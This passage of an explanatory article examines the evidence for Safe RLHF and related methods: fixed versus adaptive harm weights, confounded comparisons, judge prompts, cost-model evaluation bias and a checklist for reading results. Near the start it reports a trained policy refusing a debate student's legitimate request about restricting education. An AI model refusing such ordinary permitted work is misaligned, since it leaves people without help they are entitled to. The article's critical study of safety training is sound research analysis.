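The paper also includes five attacks that worked on an earlier policy. The final policy refuses all five, including one that asks for the advantages of restricting access to education, which a student preparing for a debate might reasonably want to know. The researchers chose these examples to show failures that had been fixed, so we can't infer much from them about how often the policy refuses.

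### What could have caused the improvement

Several parts of the training could explain the gain, and only one comparison bears on the multiplier:

| Possible cause | Comparison in the paper | What else differed |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts and labels each round | Earlier and later rounds | Reward model, cost model, reference model and training settings |
| Separate labels for helpfulness and harm | Ordinary RLHF on one overall preference | The training objective |
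| A cost model trained on rankings and labels | A safety classifier's scores used as the cost | Possibly the scale of the costs |
| The adaptive multiplier | Seven fixed weights | Possibly the KL penalty and the balance with the supervised loss |

Training on a single overall preference made the policy much more helpful but improved harmlessness far less than Safe RLHF did. That run had neither separate labels nor a harm limit, so the comparison can't show which of the two mattered. To measure the effect of the new data, the researchers would have needed to run another method, such as a fixed weight, through the same three rounds.

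Later work from the same group suggests that data quality matters a great deal. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji and colleagues trained three Alpaca models, built on successive generations of Llama, in three ways. They used Safe RLHF on BeaverTails, ordinary RLHF on their new dataset's overall preferences, and Safe RLHF on the new dataset's separate preferences. The table gives each policy's win rate against its own starting model, with helpfulness first and harmlessness second:

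| Starting model | Safe RLHF, BeaverTails | Ordinary RLHF, new data | Safe RLHF, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-1 | 76.8% / 83.7% | 81.4% / 86.1% | 87.3% / 86.5% |
| Alpaca-2 | 78.7% / 63.8% | 84.3% / 88.6% | 87.4% / 94.0% |
| Alpaca-3 | 74.9% / 77.1% | 82.5% / 86.8% | 87.8% / 92.5% |

Ordinary RLHF on the new data beat Safe RLHF on the old data in all six comparisons. On the new data, switching from ordinary RLHF to Safe RLHF added 0.4 to 5.9 points. Keeping Safe RLHF but replacing the old data with the new added 2.8 to 30.2 points, a larger gain in every case. The test prompts may have resembled the new dataset more closely, which would exaggerate its advantage. Even so, a developer with weak labels should probably improve them before working on the multiplier.

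The smaller gain from Safe RLHF is still worthwhile, but the labels and the algorithm changed at the same time. A run with separate labels and a fixed weight would have shown how much the adaptive λ contributed.

### The comparison with seven fixed weights

Dai and colleagues trained policies with fixed weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and used GPT-4 to compare each policy with Alpaca-7B. Weights of 0.5 and below, or 5 and above, improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better, but the researchers considered the improvements inferior to Safe RLHF's.

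A finer grid of weights might change this result, depending on how the policies trained with weights of 1 and 2 lost to Safe RLHF. In theory, raising the weight lowers both the average cost and the helpfulness objective. If both policies were less helpful and more harmful than Safe RLHF's, no fixed weight could match it on both measures, because any weight above 1 would also lose on helpfulness and any weight below 2 would also lose on harm. But if the weight of 1 lost only on harm and the weight of 2 only on helpfulness, a weight of 1.5 might match it. The paper's plots of the win rates show which case applies.

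The first case would conflict with the theory that the right fixed weight leads to the same policy, unless training stopped before reaching the optimum or the runs differed in more than the weight.

The most obvious omissions from the grid are weights of 3 and 4. The adaptive run started at λ = 1 and may have reached about 6, so it probably passed through values missing from the grid. A small change in weight had a large effect in the earlier two-response example, though the change would be more gradual across thousands of different prompts.

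Random variation could also account for some of the difference. The paper mentions no repeated seeds, and in Han's later experiments the harm rate varied by several points between seeds. With 300 test prompts, a 70% win rate also has a margin of error of about 5 points, so two policies would need to differ by about 7 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

Tuning is harder to assess because the paper doesn't report how many combinations of settings the researchers tried. The fixed-weight method needs only a weight, whereas the adaptive method needs a threshold, a starting λ and a step size. If the researchers tuned the other PPO settings on Safe RLHF and reused them for the fixed-weight runs, those runs were at a disadvantage.

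The size of the training signal may also have differed. Safe RLHF divides the reward and cost terms by 1 + λ, but the printed formula for fixed weights does not. Unless the code rescaled the signal elsewhere, the supervised loss had a third as much influence, relative to those terms, at a fixed weight of 2 as in Safe RLHF at λ = 2.

GPT-4's instructions also made the harmlessness measure depend partly on helpfulness. The harmlessness prompt favours a response that "follows the user's instructions and provides harmless information", and calls for responses that are already safe to be more helpful, so the more informative of two equally safe responses should win. This penalises curt refusals, which could make a model trained with a high fixed weight lose on both measures.

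A fairer test would give each method the same number of runs, such as five thresholds and five fixed weights with three seeds each. Both methods should use the same KL penalty and loss scale, and one of the fixed weights should be the value at which λ settled. The existing comparison is reasonable evidence that adapting λ can find a good balance without a search over weights, but much weaker evidence that no fixed weight could do as well.

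### Safe RLHF-V

*Safe RLHF-V* provides a second comparison with fixed weights, for models that take images as well as text. Ji and colleagues built a dataset, BeaverTails-V, with about 32,000 prompts in 20 harm categories. They collected images through web searches and had a vision-language model write eight prompts for each image.

The harm in BeaverTails-V prompts is meant to depend on the image. The open model Qwen2-VL-7B gave unsafe responses to 3.6% of these prompts when it saw only the text, and to 27.6% when it also saw the images. On SPA-VL, an earlier dataset, adding the images raised the rate only from 4.0% to 10.8%.

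The cost model needed more data than the reward model. With 5,000 preference pairs, the reward model ranked 82.2% of test pairs correctly and the cost model only 54.5%, barely better than guessing. With 30,000 pairs, the figures were 86.3% and 80.4%.

The limit still applies to average cost, as in Safe RLHF. The main change is the ceiling on λ described above. The paper calls it a "Budget Bound", although it caps the multiplier, not the amount of harm. The researchers also added a coefficient that weights the safe-or-unsafe labels in the cost model's loss.

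The paper's main text gives an additive rule for λ with a ceiling, but its appendix repeats Safe RLHF's logarithmic rule without one. The reported decline of λ to zero fits the additive rule, because λ never reaches zero under the logarithmic rule. Anyone reproducing the work may want to check which rule the released code uses.

GPT-4o compared each trained policy with its starting model on five test sets. The table gives simple averages of the published win rates, with the lowest and highest in brackets:

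| Starting model | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 67.6% (57.9–85.2%) | 75.3% (61.3–81.4%) |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 70.7% (60.5–78.0%) | 72.9% (57.8–87.3%) |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 66.7% (53.4–83.2%) | 67.1% (62.2–72.2%) |

Every win rate is above 50%, so the method improved both measures on all three models. The abstract reports gains of 34.2% for safety and 34.3% for helpfulness. These are probably relative to the 50% that two equal models would score, since an increase from 50% to 67% is only 17 percentage points but 34% in relative terms.

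Safe RLHF-V did not always produce the safest policy. On BeaverTails-V, PPO using only safety preferences raised LLaVA-1.5's safety win rate to 95.7%, compared with 57.9% for Safe RLHF-V. The argument for the constrained method is that it also improves helpfulness.

The fixed-weight test used Qwen2-VL-7B. As the fixed weight increased, the win rates rose and then fell, and extreme weights produced gibberish. When λ was adaptive, its starting value made little difference. Ji and colleagues say a fixed weight can hardly do well on both measures unless someone chooses it carefully, which implies that a carefully chosen one might. The experiment therefore supports adapting λ to avoid tuning, but it doesn't show whether this beats the best fixed weight.

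A safety win in these results doesn't always mean less harm. The judge scored harmlessness from −3 to 3, gave a bare refusal 0 and had to pick a winner even when two responses seemed equally safe. In one published example, a user asks how to coerce colleagues without anyone noticing. The starting model simply declines, while the trained model discourages coercion and suggests ethical ways to influence people. The judge rated the trained model's response safer. It may well be a better answer, but the refusal was also harmless.

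### Tests by other groups

Safe RLHF, BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF and Safe RLHF-V share several authors, so results from other groups are valuable. None of the tests below repeats the original three rounds, but together they show how much a harm rate depends on the test:

| Test of a Safe RLHF policy | Judge | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues, own evaluation set | People | 2.45% |
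| Pandit and colleagues, 1,000 test prompts | People | At least 7.2% |
| Peng and colleagues, PKU-SafeRLHF prompts | Cost model used in training | 9.4% |
| Pandit and colleagues, JailbreakBench | People | 43.0% |
| Peng and colleagues, mostly hostile prompts | GPT-4o | 48.8% |

The policies may come from different rounds or training runs, so the rows don't contradict one another. The 7.2% in the second row is a minimum because it counts only the 72 unsafe responses that reviewers found among those the replacement cost model had passed as safe. Pandit and colleagues also defined harm more strictly.

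Other groups have reproduced the reduction in harm more clearly than the gain in helpfulness. In Peng and colleagues' Llama-3.2-3B run, for example, Safe RLHF reduced harm but also lowered average reward. The model and prompts differed from those in the original paper, so this result doesn't refute that paper's human judgements, but it suggests that developers shouldn't expect gains on both measures every time.

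### Why win rates do not carry over between papers

A win rate measures how often one model's responses are preferred to another's on a particular set of prompts. Beating a weak starting model 85% of the time may be easier than beating a strong one 60% of the time.

Comparing two policies through their win rates against the same third model is also unreliable. In the PKU-SafeRLHF results, the two Alpaca-1 policies trained with Safe RLHF had harmlessness win rates of 83.7% and 86.5% against the starting model. The Elo formula implies that the second policy would beat the first about 56% of the time, but it won 88.4% of the time in a direct comparison.

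Win rates and Elo gaps also depend on how ties are counted. On harmlessness, people preferred Pandit and colleagues' policy to P-SACPO's on 127 prompts, preferred P-SACPO's on 97 and judged the two tied on 948. Counting each tie as half a win gives a win rate of 51.3% and an Elo gap of 9 points. Leaving out the ties gives 56.7% and a gap of 47 points. Safe RLHF-V's judge wasn't allowed to declare ties, so its win rates measure something slightly different from either of these.

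### When a similar cost model does the evaluation

Training can favour harmful responses that the cost model misses, and if the same model then evaluates the policy, it misses them again. Suppose a policy gives 1,000 responses before training and another 1,000 afterwards, and the cost model raises no false alarms:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, and the cost model detects it | 450 | 20 |
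| Harmful, and the cost model misses it | 50 | 100 |
| Safe | 500 | 880 |
| Harm rate according to the cost model | 45% | 2% |
| True harm rate | 50% | 12% |

Training has made the policy much safer, but the true harm rate is six times the rate measured with the cost model. The number of harmful responses that the cost model misses has doubled, and its figures can't show this. A second cost model trained on the same labels would probably make many of the same errors. If it missed 80 of the 100 harmful responses that the first one missed, the harm rate measured with it would be 4%.

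Dai and colleagues' combined cost model has this weakness because it learned from the same three rounds of labels as the models used in training. They also had people label the responses, so the 2.45% figure doesn't depend on the cost model. BeaverTails used a fixed cost model to show that costs fell after training. This shows that the optimisation worked, but people would have to read the responses to confirm that harm fell by as much.

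*PKU-SafeRLHF* recommends reward and cost models as evaluators. Ji and colleagues found that the scores agreed closely with human judgements on responses from several models, including some unlike those in the training data. This is useful evidence that the scores can compare ordinary models, but a policy trained against the cost model is a harder test of their accuracy.

Pandit and colleagues also used their own cost model to evaluate a policy trained against it. On 120 new jailbreak prompts, the cost model classified 22 of the Safe RLHF policy's responses as safe and 106 of the new policy's, a difference of 70 percentage points. When people judged the two methods in another experiment, the difference was about 30 points. The prompts may explain some of the gap between these results, but the human result is safer to rely on.

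Scoring the responses with both groups' cost models partly checks whether the new policy's lead depends on the choice of model. On the 1,000 test prompts, the replacement cost model rated 786 of the Safe RLHF policy's responses safe and 898 of the new policy's. With Safe RLHF's cost model, the counts were 94 and 230. The two models give very different estimates of harm, but the new policy leads under both.

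### Evidence of commercial use

University-led groups ran these experiments on models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The results don't show whether commercial developers use a learned multiplier, or how well one works on a much larger model.

Dai and colleagues cite reports from OpenAI and Anthropic on using adversarial safety prompts in RLHF, and cite Meta's Llama 2 when discussing methods in which developers weight several scores by hand. Neither practice requires a learned multiplier. Clear evidence that a developer uses one would be a technical report or system card that describes a limit on a harm score and a rule for updating its weight. Separate helpfulness and safety reward models aren't enough evidence, since a developer can combine them with a fixed weight.

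### A checklist for reading a claimed improvement

1. **What is the baseline?** A comparison with the starting model shows whether the whole procedure helped. Only a comparison with fixed weights on the same data and cost model tests the adaptive λ.

2. **What else changed?** Look for new labels, extra rounds, a different KL penalty or a different learning rate. Any of these could explain the gain.

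3. **Did each method get a fair search?** Count the settings and seeds tried for each one. The fixed weights should include values close to where λ settled.

4. **Who judged harm?** Give most weight to people who didn't know which model wrote each response. Scores from the training cost model, or one trained on the same labels, show mainly that the optimisation worked.

5. **What did the judge reward?** Read the instructions to see whether a polite explanation can beat a plain refusal on harmlessness, and check how the researchers counted ties.

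6. **Did training include similar prompts?** Results on new kinds of attack are more informative than results on held-out prompts from the same source.

7. **Are there absolute rates as well as win rates?** A policy can beat a very harmful model most of the time and still be harmful. Look for the share of harmful responses and the share of legitimate requests refused, with sample sizes for both.

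8. **Did the constraint do anything?** The paper should report the threshold, the final average cost and the path of λ. If λ stayed at zero or at its ceiling, the result says little about adapting it.
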